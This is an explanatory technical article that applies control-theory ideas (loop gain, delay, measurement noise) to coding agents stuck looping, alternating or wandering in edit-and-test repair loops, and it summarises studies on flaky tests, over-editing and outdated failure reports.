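# Oscillation, looping and non-termination of AI agents in iterative repair loops

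## How an agent repair loop works, and the control terms used for it

AI agents that write software usually work in a repair loop. The agent edits code, runs tests or other automatic checks, and uses the results to edit again. The loop should end when the code works, but some loops never produce working code. Instead, the agent repeats a single action, alternates between two faulty versions, or keeps making new changes until someone stops it. Researchers have begun to describe these failures with terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with self-correcting systems such as thermostats and autopilots.

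A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, described one of these loops in *Getting stuck in a loop*, a forum thread that was online by May 2025. Cursor fixed a bug but introduced a new error. When the user asked it to fix the new error, the original bug came back, and the pattern repeated. One reply advised giving the agent one or two attempts, then asking it only to analyse the error and propose a fix, and taking that proposal to a fresh chat. The reason given was that models drift back towards mistakes already in the conversation. The same reply recommended small steps and unit tests, which are short automatic tests of single pieces of code. Nobody in the thread tested the explanation, and the user posted no log, so the thread offers little evidence about the cause. The advice is mostly about the loop around the model, specifically what text the model receives and how to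 detect harmful edits.

### One revision, step by step

The model in such an agent is a large language model, which takes in and produces text but cannot open a file or run a test. A second program, the harness, does that work, keeps the history and enforces any limits. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding systems, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The most minimal of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a harness of roughly 100 lines.

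Suppose a function called `clean` should remove the spaces at the end of a line and keep those at the start. One test, `test_padding`, fails if trailing spaces remain, and another, `test_indent`, fails if leading spaces are removed. The current code strips the spaces from both ends, so `test_indent` fails. A revision is one pass through the loop, and it begins when the harness assembles a prompt. According to Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the prompt in OpenAI's agent Codex contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may request, a description of the working environment, the user's task and the history of the run. Codex builds this history by appending every tool call and its output to the previous prompt, and replaces it with a shorter substitute when it grows too long for the model's input limit. The harness has to supply all this because language models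 retain nothing from one call to the next, as Valente notes in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) when describing a small teaching agent called Ark. If the harness drops an earlier failed fix from the prompt, the model has no record of it.

The model produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "replace this line" or "run the tests". The harness carries out each tool call and adds the output to the history. In the example, the harness changes one line of `clean`, runs both tests, and returns two results to the model.

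Those tests are one kind of check, which is any automatic test, linter (a program that looks for faults in code without running it), compiler or verifier whose result goes back to the agent. Harnesses differ in what triggers the checks. In Codex, a test run is a tool call that the model has to request. The open-source agent Aider checks for lint errors and test failures itself after applying the model's edits, and sends any problems back with the code around the error lines. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) summarises the usual cycle as inspecting code, proposing a patch, running tests and revising, with test execution as the main channel of feedback. It also describes an exception called Agentless, which locates and repairs the fault in a fixed sequence, without running code in a loop, and gets competitive results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. The loop is therefore a design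 choice, and its benefit can be examined case by case.

The model, the harness or the checks can determine when the loop stops. Codex ends its turn when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. In Ark, the model can call a special "finish" action, but the harness can reject it and continue the loop, up to a maximum number of iterations. Aider stops when no problem remains or, by default, after three rounds of correction. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, rejects the model's proposed final answer if the run has changed code without producing new evidence that the code works. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) describes a system in which only external checks can accept a result.

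A model that decides when to stop can do so while a test still fails. If the loop instead ends only when a check passes, it will keep running as long as the model fails to write a version that passes. This second failure is called non-termination, which means that the loop never meets its own stopping condition and ends only when it reaches a budget limit or a person stops it.

The trajectory of a run is the recorded sequence of its actions and their results. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses 64,380 trajectories and records each turn as the model's reasoning (where the harness exposes it), the action and the response. The state is the current code plus any history the harness includes in the prompt, which together determine the next revision. Whether an agent has gone in a circle can depend on whether we compare its code or its state. If the harness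 keeps appending to the history, the code can return to an earlier version while the state does not, because the prompt now contains a record of the intervening revisions. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studies a loop in which the model receives the current code but no history. When that loop returns to earlier code, it also returns to an earlier state, and if the model always picks its most probable output, it must repeat the same path.

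Wang-Lin and colleagues also define two rates. The repair rate is the probability that a revision turns incorrect code correct, and the damage rate is the probability that it turns correct code incorrect. They count a program as correct only if it passes every hidden test within the time limit. This makes the rates easy to measure, but they would not capture the Cursor user's problem. If one of the two bugs was always present, the program was never correct, so no edit counted as a repair or as damage, even though each edit fixed one thing and broke another. Programmers call this kind of breakage a regression, meaning that a check that passed before a revision fails after it.

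### The loop as a feedback system

Control engineers have names for the parts of any self-correcting system. In a heated house, a thermometer measures the room's temperature, a thermostat compares it with the temperature set on the dial, and the furnace runs while the room is too cold. The lecture notes *ECE 486 Control Systems* call the system being controlled the plant, and the rule that turns sensor signals into actuator signals the control law. The remaining terms apply to a repair loop roughly as follows.

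| Control term | Heated house | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Target | temperature on the dial | code that passes every check |
| Sensor | thermometer | tests, linters, compiler |
| Error | gap between dial and room | the checks that fail |
| Controller | thermostat | the agent |
| Actuator | furnace | the tool that edits files |
| Controlled object (plant) | the room | the code |

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, set out nearly this mapping for code generation. The codebase is their plant, the language model is their regulator, and the feedback is a list of ones and zeros recording whether each test passed. Practitioners use similar terms. Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) calls tests and linters "sensors" and compares the harness to a governor that regulates the code towards a desired state. The mapping is attractive because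 control theory already explains oscillation. A heating system can swing around its target temperature if it reacts too strongly to each error (high loop gain) or acts on old readings (delay), and it may settle into a limit cycle, a repeating swing that nearby motions converge on.

The mapping is loose for the error, the term that matters most to those explanations. When a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and reads 17, the error has a size (three degrees) and a direction (too cold). Even a thermostat that can only switch the furnace on or off uses the direction. A failing test shows that something is wrong, but rarely how far the code is from a correct version or which way to change it. Some failures do contain numbers, as when a test expects 10 and receives 12, but that difference doesn't measure how much of the code must change. The fix might be one character or a new design. The number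 of failing tests is not much more useful, because one missing bracket can make forty tests fail and a deep fault may make only one fail.

The agent receives feedback as text, which can contain hints about the correction. If `test_indent` reports that it expected two leading spaces and found none, a competent model can work out what to restore. The model infers the direction of the correction from the message, whereas a thermostat gets it from its sensor. Designers can make that direction more explicit in the message. Böckeler suggests linter messages that include instructions for the correction, and *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* reports the benefit in its title. One of the policies the paper compares returns the original error message with no explicit repair fields.

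The target is also less definite than a numerical target, because the user wants software that behaves properly and the checks only stand in for that. Böckeler notes that no sensor can establish correctness if the human never clearly specified what they wanted. A loop can therefore reach its target, with every check passing, and still leave the user with a broken program.

Researchers also disagree about which part is the controller. Wang and colleagues treat the model as the controller. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that it is the harness, because the model receives only the part of the state that the harness puts in the prompt. They conclude that stability and "control lag", the number of steps between when a fault is detected and when a corrective signal reaches the model, are properties of the harness and do not improve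 with a better model.

Data from Ma and colleagues partly support them. The relation between run length and success varies between agents, and the choice of framework (their word for what surrounds the model) explains 64% of that variation, compared with 10% for the model family. But the study also found that within one framework, Mini-SWE-Agent, weak models finished in compact runs while strong ones explored for more than 40 turns. Since the harness determines what the model receives and when, and the model produces the edit that follows, it seems most sensible to treat the two together, the agent, as the controller.

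Unlike a thermostat, this controller has no fixed control law. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey the use of language models in physical systems such as power grids and vehicles. They list three ways a model differs from a conventional supervisory controller: its output can differ for identical prompts, it comes in discrete tokens instead of continuous values, and it may be plausible but wrong. They propose letting the model adjust goals and limits while a fast, certified inner controller keeps the machine stable. An ordinary coding agent has no such inner controller, and the model's edits go straight into the code.

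### Three symptoms

Users tend to call every stuck agent "looping", a word that covers at least three patterns that differ in what repeats. The short logs below are invented and use the function `clean` from above.

In the first, the agent repeats one action and gets the same result:

```
1  run tests        test_indent FAILED
2  open clean.py    return line.strip()
3  open clean.py    return line.strip()
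4  open clean.py    return line.strip()
```

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop this way, as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with identical arguments and returns the same observation. In its example, an agent counting clusters of online servers on a grid issues the same search three times without marking the server it has found as visited, so the search keeps returning the same coordinates. The definition suits searching better than repairing. If an agent edits the code, reruns the tests and gets the identical failure, this counts as a repeat under *DeLoop*'s rule, even though the agent has learned that the edit did not help. Wang and colleagues describe a related fault, "feedback blindness", in which the model produces its previous plan again even though the test output is in its prompt. Under Ark's standing instructions, the model should not repeat a read or a search unless it still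 needs missing information.

The Cursor user's complaint fits a different pattern, alternation between states:

```
1  edit: return line           test_indent passed   test_padding FAILED
2  edit: return line.strip()   test_indent FAILED   test_padding passed
3  edit: return line           test_indent passed   test_padding FAILED
4  edit: return line.strip()   test_indent FAILED   test_padding passed
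```

Each edit in this log changes the code and fixes the failure that prompted it. Because each action differs from the one before, the loop is visible only when the code is compared with the version two steps back. Both tests can be satisfied at once by `line.rstrip()`, which strips only the end of the line. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) measures one form of alternation, the "reimplementation loop", by counting code elements that are present at one turn, disappear by a later one and then reappear. Counting whole functions would not detect the alternation in this log, because `clean` exists throughout and only its contents change.

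A repair loop oscillates only if the code itself alternates between versions. Alternating actions are often a good sign. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a test of agents that build whole repositories, found that high-performing models showed a strong cycle of editing and testing, while weaker ones moved between listing and reading files, often without any edit in between. Ma and colleagues measure verbatim repetition and short-range back-and-forth separately, but they compute the second from kinds of action and their context, so a healthy cycle of editing and testing can also raise it.

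An agent can also wander without end and never return to anything:

```
1  edit: return line.strip("\t")               test_padding FAILED
2  edit: return line.replace("  ", " ")        both tests FAILED
3  edit: return " ".join(line.split())         test_indent FAILED
4  edit: return re.sub(r"\s+$", " ", line)     test_padding FAILED
```

Another Cursor user reported something similar in *Cursor Auto mode enter and endless loop of of let me check*. The agent was still working when the user came back after about ten minutes away. The user calls this repetition, but the quoted output moves from one guess to another, first that the program does not recognise certain fields as part of a form, then that the form's structure is wrong. Wandering is the hardest of these patterns to recognise as it happens, because every version is new and the log looks the same as it would during slow progress.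 If a fifth edit had changed the code to `line.rstrip()`, both tests would have passed, and the first four lines of the log would have been the same.

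## Loop gain: how strongly the agent reacts to an error

In control theory, a loop can alternate because each correction is too large and overshoots the target, so the next one has to reverse direction. The loop gain is the size of a correction divided by the size of the error that prompted it. Calculating it requires an error with a size and a direction, which failing tests rarely provide. The calculation is easier for text length, because a text can be too long or too short by a known number of words.

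### The gain equation

Suppose a user asks for 200 words and the agent writes 240. The error, e, is 40 words. If the loop gain is g, the next revision removes g × 40 words, and what remains is

new error = e − g·e = (1 − g)·e

Every later revision multiplies the error by (1 − g) again. The table gives the error as a number of words, which is negative when the text is too short.

| Gain g | Start | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Behaviour |
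|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | slow approach |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | exact correction |
| 1.5 | 40 | −20 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | shrinking alternation |
| 2 | 40 | −40 | 40 | −40 | 40 | endless alternation |
| 2.5 | 40 | −60 | 90 | −135 | 202.5 | growing alternation |

With a gain between 0 and 1, the text stays too long but gets closer to the target each time. With a gain between 1 and 2, each revision overshoots, but by less than the previous error, so the loop still settles. The swings stay the same size only if the gain is exactly 2. At 1.9 they slowly fade, and at 2.1 they slowly grow. If an agent alternates steadily for a long time, the cause is therefore probably something other than a constant gain.

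Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, follows the same equation in its simplest case. It reduces a loss by moving a parameter x against the slope of that loss. If the loss is ½·a·x², the slope is a·x, and a step of size η turns x into (1 − ηa)·x, so the gain is ηa. If ηa is above 1, each step overshoots the minimum, and if it is above 2, each step also lands further from the minimum than the last.

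Under the equation, a loop can also get stuck without overshooting. If the gain is zero, the text stays 40 words too long however many times the agent revises it. The user again sees an agent going in circles, but telling it to make smaller edits would not help, because its edits are already doing nothing to shorten the text. If the whole state stops changing, including any history in the prompt, the loop has reached a fixed point, a state that it maps to itself.

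### How models respond to exact feedback

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, measured how language models respond to errors of this kind. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check. The tasks came in three families of 480 cases each:

- Exact length: the text must have a set number of words, between 10 and 500, and contain three to five required words or phrases.
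- Lexical: certain words must appear, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a given sentence.
- Compositional: the text must have a set number of sentences, and must also avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length limit.

The model writes a first draft, and a verifier program lists every rule the draft breaks. For length, the list includes the current word count, the target and the number of words to add or remove. The model then revises, with its earlier drafts and their feedback still in the prompt, until a draft satisfies every rule or the model has made eight revisions. The verifier uses the same fixed rules to give feedback and to judge success, so wrong or missing feedback can't explain a failure.

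The success rate after eight revisions, averaged over the three families, ranged from 17.4% for Alibaba's very small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Larger models did not always do better. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, slightly above the 72.6% of Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times as large.

The exact-length tasks match the gain equation most closely. This table shows the percentage of cases that five of the models had solved by each point.

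| Model | First draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 4 | Revision 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 16.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

A model with a gain of exactly 1 that also kept the required phrases would finish in one revision. Even the strongest models usually needed more than one, although the verifier's feedback gave the exact number of words to add or remove. They succeeded because their later revisions kept closing the gap, whereas Qwen3 14B made almost no progress after its fourth revision.

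The models' success rates differ mainly because of how they revise, not because the weaker models start from worse drafts. Jiang and colleagues tested this by giving pairs of models identical first drafts on 240 exact-length cases. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Llama's lead was larger when both models in a pair started from the other model's drafts. For example, Llama succeeded on 85.4% of GLM's drafts, while GLM succeeded on 8.3%.

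The researchers then measured something close to the gain. They kept the drafts fixed and changed only the target, so that the verifier's feedback called for adding or removing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. They tested ten versions of openly available models, none among the strongest in the main test. For each request they recorded the median change in word count, and plotting this against the requested change gives a response curve. Exact correction is a straight diagonal line, and the gain at any point is the actual change divided by the requested change.

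The curves departed from the diagonal in several ways. A model over-corrects when it changes more words than the verifier requested (a gain above 1) and under-corrects when it changes fewer (a gain below 1). Qwen3 32B could remove too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen one, so a single value of g can't describe it. With a gain of 1.5 for deletions and 0.5 for additions, a text 40 words too long would overshoot once, becoming 20 words too short, and then approach the target slowly, at 10 and then 5 words too short.

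Some models also had a dead zone, a range of requests to which they barely responded. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a median change of zero for every request between removing 10 words and adding 20. A model like this may correct a large error and then stall close to the target while the verifier still reports a failure. The two base models tested, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, had dead zones for deletions. Instruction tuning largely removed the dead zone in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, tuning cut the share of edits that made the error larger from 47.3% to 14.2%, partly because the share that left the word count unchanged rose from 35.9% to 49.8%.

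Extra revisions help little once a model has stopped responding to errors. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs, 24 from each of six models, up to revision 32. Llama 3.1 8B solved ten of its 24, while the other five models together solved two of their 120. However, 19 of the 144 runs ended early because they reached the model's input limit. Many of the failed runs in the main test had already ended with the model repeating the same draft.

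Gain explains less of the difference in success than the equation would suggest. Gemma 2 9B had one of the better response curves, fairly close to the diagonal in both directions, yet it solved only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, probably because a median hides scatter. If a model's edits average the right size but vary by several words, it will often come close to the target but seldom hit it. Llama 3.1 8B did far better, though its edits also varied widely. It moved in the right direction 90.1% of the time, but Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that about 17% of its edits changed the length by more than twice the requested amount, a gain above 2. Overshooting by that much is easy when the request is for one or two words.

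The response curves also poorly predicted what models did in full runs. Across nine model versions, predictions from each model's own curve missed the actual change in length by 15.5 words on average, compared with 17.4 for a single curve shared by all of them. But for six of the nine, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve. A model's gain on a fresh draft evidently differs from its gain several revisions into a run, when the prompt also contains a history of failed attempts.

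### Reacting to noise

So far the error has been known exactly. Suppose instead that each measurement is off by a random amount, n, which averages zero, has variance s² (the average squared size of the random error) and is independent from one measurement to the next. The agent now corrects e + n instead of e:

new error = e − g·(e + n) = (1 − g)·e − g·n

Each revision shrinks the old error but adds some of the measurement's noise to the text. After many revisions the two effects balance. If V is the variance of the remaining error, then V = (1 − g)²·V + g²·s², which gives

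V = g·s² / (2 − g)

for any gain between 0 and 2. Lucas and Saccucci give the same expression for the variance of a weighted moving average, a statistic that factories use to monitor production. The match is exact because a loop with gain g is in effect averaging its recent measurements, and a low gain averages over more of them.

If the word counter is typically off by 6 words, the text will typically be off by about 3.5 words at a gain of 0.5, 6 at a gain of 1, and more than 10 at a gain of 1.5. A gain of 1 is ideal when the measurements are exact, but here it copies all of the noise into the text. A very low gain filters out most of the noise but is slow. At 0.1, an initial error of 40 words takes 22 revisions to fall below 4.

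The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to demonstrate the same effect. An operator drops marbles through the funnel at a target on a table, and each marble rolls a little way in a random direction before it stops. Reshef's *The Funnel Experiment* reproduces Deming's results for 15 drops along a line. The worst miss was 5 units when the operator left the funnel aimed at the target, and 10 when the operator moved it after every drop to cancel the last miss. The operator was correcting pure noise with a gain of 1. Each new miss combined the correction for the previous marble's random error with the new marble's own error, which doubles the variance of the misses in the long run.

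Another of Deming's rules places the funnel opposite the last miss, measured from the target rather than from the funnel's current position. This reverses the funnel's existing error instead of removing it, much as a gain of 2 does. From the third drop on, the marbles fell on alternate sides of the target, except for the last, which landed on it. The worst miss was 16. Deming called such adjustments tampering, which Reshef defines as making harmful changes in reaction to chance events.

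The funnel experiment is easy to over-apply because its funnel starts out correctly aimed and every miss is pure chance. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that such situations are uncommon in continuous-process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. A correction helps if the error would still be there at the next measurement. An agent should therefore react to a real bug, which will still be there on the next test run, whereas a random failure may be gone by then.

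### Flaky tests and false alarms

Programmers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a study of Travis CI, a service that runs a project's tests after each change, in which developers manually restarted 1.72% of all builds and nearly half of those passed the second time. Developers presumably restarted the builds they already suspected, so that share isn't the overall rate of flaky failures. Small rates add up across a test suite. If 40 tests each fail at random 1% of the time, about a third of runs will contain at least one false failure.

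*Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans* (2026), a blog post, describes how an agent can over-react to a flaky test. The agent makes a correct fix, but an unrelated test happens to fail. The agent responds by editing unrelated code, the test happens to pass on the next run, and the agent concludes that its edit worked. People on a project learn which failures to ignore, but an agent knows this only if someone puts it in the prompt. The mechanism is plausible, and *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), a report on a repair agent at Meta, includes a developer's comment that one failure was almost certainly due to a flaky test. Neither source measures how often agents make such edits.

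In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested how agents react when there is no error to correct. They gave agents 200 real bug reports for which the correct fix was already in the code, so the right response was to leave the program alone. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. These were outdated reports, not random test failures, but the results show how readily agents edit working code when someone tells them it is broken.

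Instructions changed this behaviour considerably. With only the bug report in the prompt, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. An instruction to reproduce the bug first lowered this to 47.5%. The figure rose to 88.5% only when the prompt also allowed the agent to stop if there was nothing to fix. But the same instruction made agents too passive when Gloaguen and colleagues tested code with an incorrect or incomplete fix, which the agent should have changed. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left that code alone in 77.3% of cases with the plain report and 93.6% with the added instruction. Lowering the gain in the equation has a similar drawback, since a loop that reacts less to noise also reacts less to real errors.

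Rerunning a failed test before editing is a better-targeted way to react less. A test that fails at random 5% of the time will fail twice in a row only 0.25% of the time, if the two runs are independent, while a real bug will normally fail both times. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) applies this idea to the tasks used for training software agents, and discards the 6.8% of candidates whose results were inconsistent over three reruns. Google's FlowAgent, which repairs failing tests before developers submit their changes, skips tests already known to be flaky and tests that were failing before the developer's change (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, *Catching Developers in the Flow*, 2026).

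That second filter matters because reruns can't catch every false alarm. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (2026) describes a night on which 49 of 168 test runs failed on a social app built almost entirely by AI agents. Many of the failures were unrelated to the changes under test. The tests shared one set of sample data, and changing it for one test broke others. These failures happened every time, so a rerun would only have confirmed them. Agents patched the symptom in one proposed change, and then another change failed for the same reason. The developer estimates that the agents used about two million tokens (the units of text that models process) on this work.

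The most thorough remedy is to repair the flaky test itself, which lowers s² and lets the agent react strongly to errors. *Lessons Learned from Fixing Flaky Tests with Claude* (2026) shows that agents can help with this. Its developer used Anthropic's Claude to track down causes of flakiness, and fewer than one run in ten now has a flaky failure. Some of Claude's proposed fixes were wrong, though, and the developer warns that it is easy to accept them all. Agents may also be adding to the noise. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used automatic analysis of test code and flagged agent-written tests as potentially flaky at an average rate of 0.435, compared with 0.301 for human-written ones. Only running the tests repeatedly can confirm that they are flaky.

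### When a check only passes or fails

Most checks in a repair loop return only a pass or a fail, sometimes with a message. A fail has no size to divide the correction by, so the gain is undefined. The formula for noise can't be used for the same reason. We can still measure how often a check fails on good code and how often the agent then edits that code.

The gain depends on how we measure the error, and the tests don't determine which measure to use. If we use the number of failing tests, the error can't fall below zero, so the loop can't overshoot, which is how the gain equation produces alternation. In the earlier `clean` example, the agent alternated between stripping no spaces and stripping them from both ends, and exactly one test failed after every edit. Measured by failing tests, the error never changed, so the gain was zero. If we instead count "strips too much" as +1 and "strips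 too little" as −1, the error changed sign with each edit, so the gain was 2.

The size of an edit, at least, can be measured, and people often complain that agents change too much. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined this in 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who had fixed the same issue, but most of the additional edits were tests and documentation. The researchers then undid each block of changed code separately and reran the tests to see whether the fix needed it. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unnecessary, compared with about 14% for developers. Under a stricter method that also compared how the program behaved, the developers' share of unnecessary blocks was 4.5 percentage points lower than the agents'.

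Large patches are therefore poor evidence of over-correction. The agents were also not much less precise when they revised their own fixes. In those revisions, 29% of the code was unnecessary, compared with 25% in first fixes. But Goel and colleagues included only runs that ended with a working program, so agents that got stuck may have edited quite differently.

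## Delay: acting on results that describe an earlier version

The gain equation assumes that each correction responds to the current error. When the feedback describes an earlier version, a loop can swing from one side of the target to the other even if every correction exactly matches the reported error. The delay, d, is the number of revisions the agent makes between producing a version and acting on feedback about it. An agent that waits an hour for its tests without editing anything has a delay of zero, while one that makes two edits during a ten-second test run and then acts on the result has a delay of two.

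### The delay equation

If e(t) is the error after revision t, a loop with gain g and delay d follows

e(t + 1) = e(t) − g·e(t − d)

With d = 0, this is the earlier gain equation, and a gain of 1 removes the whole error in one revision. With a delay of one revision, the same gain makes the error oscillate forever. Suppose the last two drafts of a text were both 40 words too long. The agent removes 40 words, which makes the length correct. The next word count still describes the longer draft, so the agent removes another 40. The count after that describes the correct draft, so the agent changes nothing, and the text stays 40 words short. The next two counts both describe a text 40 words too short, so the agent adds 40 words twice, which makes the text 40 words too long again. In units of 40 words, the repeating sequence of errors is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0.

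The table shows the error in words for four gains, all with a delay of one revision.

| Gain g | Start | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Revision 5 | Revision 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | −40 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 40 | −20 | −80 | −50 | 70 | 145 | 40 |

With this delay, a gain of 1.5 produces swings that grow, whereas they shrank without it. A gain of 0.5 now overshoots too, and only gains up to 0.25 avoid overshooting.

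To find the highest safe gain for any delay, look for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. Picture the error as the height of a point moving round a circle, turning through the same angle θ at each revision. The step between two successive positions is 2·sin(θ/2) times the radius, and the equation requires it to be g times the radius, so g = 2·sin(θ/2). The step must also point directly against the position d revisions earlier, which is true first at θ = π/(2d + 1). The loop therefore settles only if g is positive and

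g < 2·sin(π/(4d + 2))

At the limit itself, one full swing takes 4d + 2 revisions.

| Delay d | Gain must stay below | Revisions per full swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 |

With a delay of five revisions, an agent that corrects just a third of each reported error will produce growing swings. The last column also helps diagnose delay, because a loop with zero delay alternates strictly between two versions, while a delayed loop keeps moving in one direction for several revisions before it turns. An agent that undoes its own edit at every revision is therefore poor evidence of delay, at least of the kind in this equation.

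The equation works well for training neural networks, where errors have a size and a direction. In asynchronous training, many machines compute corrections to one network at once, so the network has usually changed by the time a given correction arrives. Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019) derived the same limit for this case in *At Stability's Edge*. The gain here is the step size times the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the loss's slope changes near the minimum. They then trained an image classifier without delay until it settled, introduced a delay, and recorded which step sizes drove the network away from its solution. The largest safe step size fell roughly in inverse proportion to the delay, as the equation predicts.

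### Delayed verification among language models

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied the same mathematics to groups of agents that discuss a claim while a verifier corrects them. Each agent's belief is a number. In every round, agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, some of which are fixed at the truth, and the verifier pushes them towards the truth according to what they believed d rounds ago. A constant term represents faulty agents that keep pulling the group away. Apart from that term, the network separates into independent equations of the form

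e(t + 1) = a·e(t) − b·e(t − d)

where a is the share of the error that remains after the agents' exchange with each other, and b is the strength of verification. As a approaches 1, the limit on b approaches the one in the table above. Lower values of a make the group more tolerant of a late verifier. At a delay of two rounds, the limit rises from 0.618 to 1 as a falls from 1 to 0.

To test this with language models, Itkin gave three agents eight questions with numerical answers. In each round, the harness took an agent's current estimate, subtracted half of the error from an earlier round, and passed the result to the agent as a suggestion. Subtracting half of the error is a gain of 0.5, which is stable with no delay but well above the limit of 0.285 for a delay of five rounds. The prompt told the agents to follow the suggestion and their peers' estimates, and to use no outside knowledge.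 In the largest of the six models, Qwen3.6-35B, the typical fluctuation was almost five times as large with the five-round delay. Five of the six models showed a statistically significant increase. Without the delay, almost no runs overshot the true answer on both sides. With it, 96% to 100% of those five models' runs did, compared with 58% for the sixth, Mistral-Nemo.

The September 2026 revision of the paper corrected an indexing mistake in this experiment. The two delays that the code had labelled 1 and 6 were actually 0 and 5. The experiment still compares a stable rule with an unstable one, but Itkin withdrew a claim that only the combination of low gain and short delay was stable. The result for five of six models comes from an exploratory analysis of all runs. The original plan was to compare only runs in which the estimates moved by more than a set amount, and two of the models had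 no such runs at zero delay.

The harness computed the delayed correction and the prompt told the models to follow it, so the experiment shows that models can pass on an unstable correction rule without damping it. It doesn't show whether ordinary verification follows such a rule. Itkin tested that separately on 400 factual questions, with three agents, four peers that always gave wrong answers, and a verifier that responded either immediately or five rounds late. The agents often declined to answer, and an abstention is neither true nor false. Depending on how the abstentions are counted, the delay could have increased or decreased the fluctuation in errors, so the study doesn't settle the question. In earlier, smaller experiments, answers sometimes kept changing with no delay at all.

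Itkin also states that none of this demonstrates a limit cycle. In the linear equation, errors grow without end above the limit. At the limit, the size of the swing depends on the starting error, so a text that starts 10 words off target swings by 10 words and one that starts 40 off swings by 40. A stable limit cycle would draw both towards the same swing. The experiments with models were too short to distinguish a lasting oscillation from a temporary one.

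Itkin gives a small example of delay producing a repeating pattern when the error can't fall below zero, as with a count of failing tests. Suppose each revision breaks one test and repairs as many as the previous version's report listed, up to two. Starting from no failures, the count runs 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and repeats. This cycle depends on both the delay and the new failures. With current reports, the count would settle at one, and if the revisions broke nothing, it would fall to zero and stay there even with the delay.

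### Outdated failure reports and correct code

An outdated test report can cause a wrong edit, even though a failing test usually gives no numerical error. Suppose an agent has just changed `clean` from `line.strip()` to `line.rstrip()`, which passes both tests. The harness then supplies the report from before the edit, in which `test_indent` failed because two leading spaces were missing. If the agent assumes the report describes the current code, it will look for a fault that no longer exists.

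Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured how often acting on an outdated report breaks correct code. They took 27 short Python tasks from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and saved one faulty and one correct program for each. A model received the correct program with one of five kinds of feedback and made a single revision, with the option to return the code unchanged. One kind of feedback was an outdated report, which came from the faulty program but was presented in the prompt as current. Because every comparison started from identical code, earlier edits could not explain the differences. The researchers ran each combination of task, feedback and model five times, giving 135 revisions per kind of feedback for each model. This table shows how many of those revisions broke the correct program.

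| Feedback | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, current code | 0 | 4 |
| Detailed report, current code | 5 | 4 |
| No feedback | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of matched length | 2 | 17 |
| Outdated failure report | 12 | 34 |

For the 14B model, the damage rate was 25.2% with outdated reports and 3.0% with current ones. This gap of 22.2 percentage points remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though its 95% confidence interval is wide (8.9 to 37.0 points). The outdated content explains only part of the gap. Neutral text, which mentioned neither the task nor any test, led to 17 broken programs, compared with 34 for outdated reports, and that difference did not remain significant after correction. A current report probably also protects correct code, because it shows that the tests pass.

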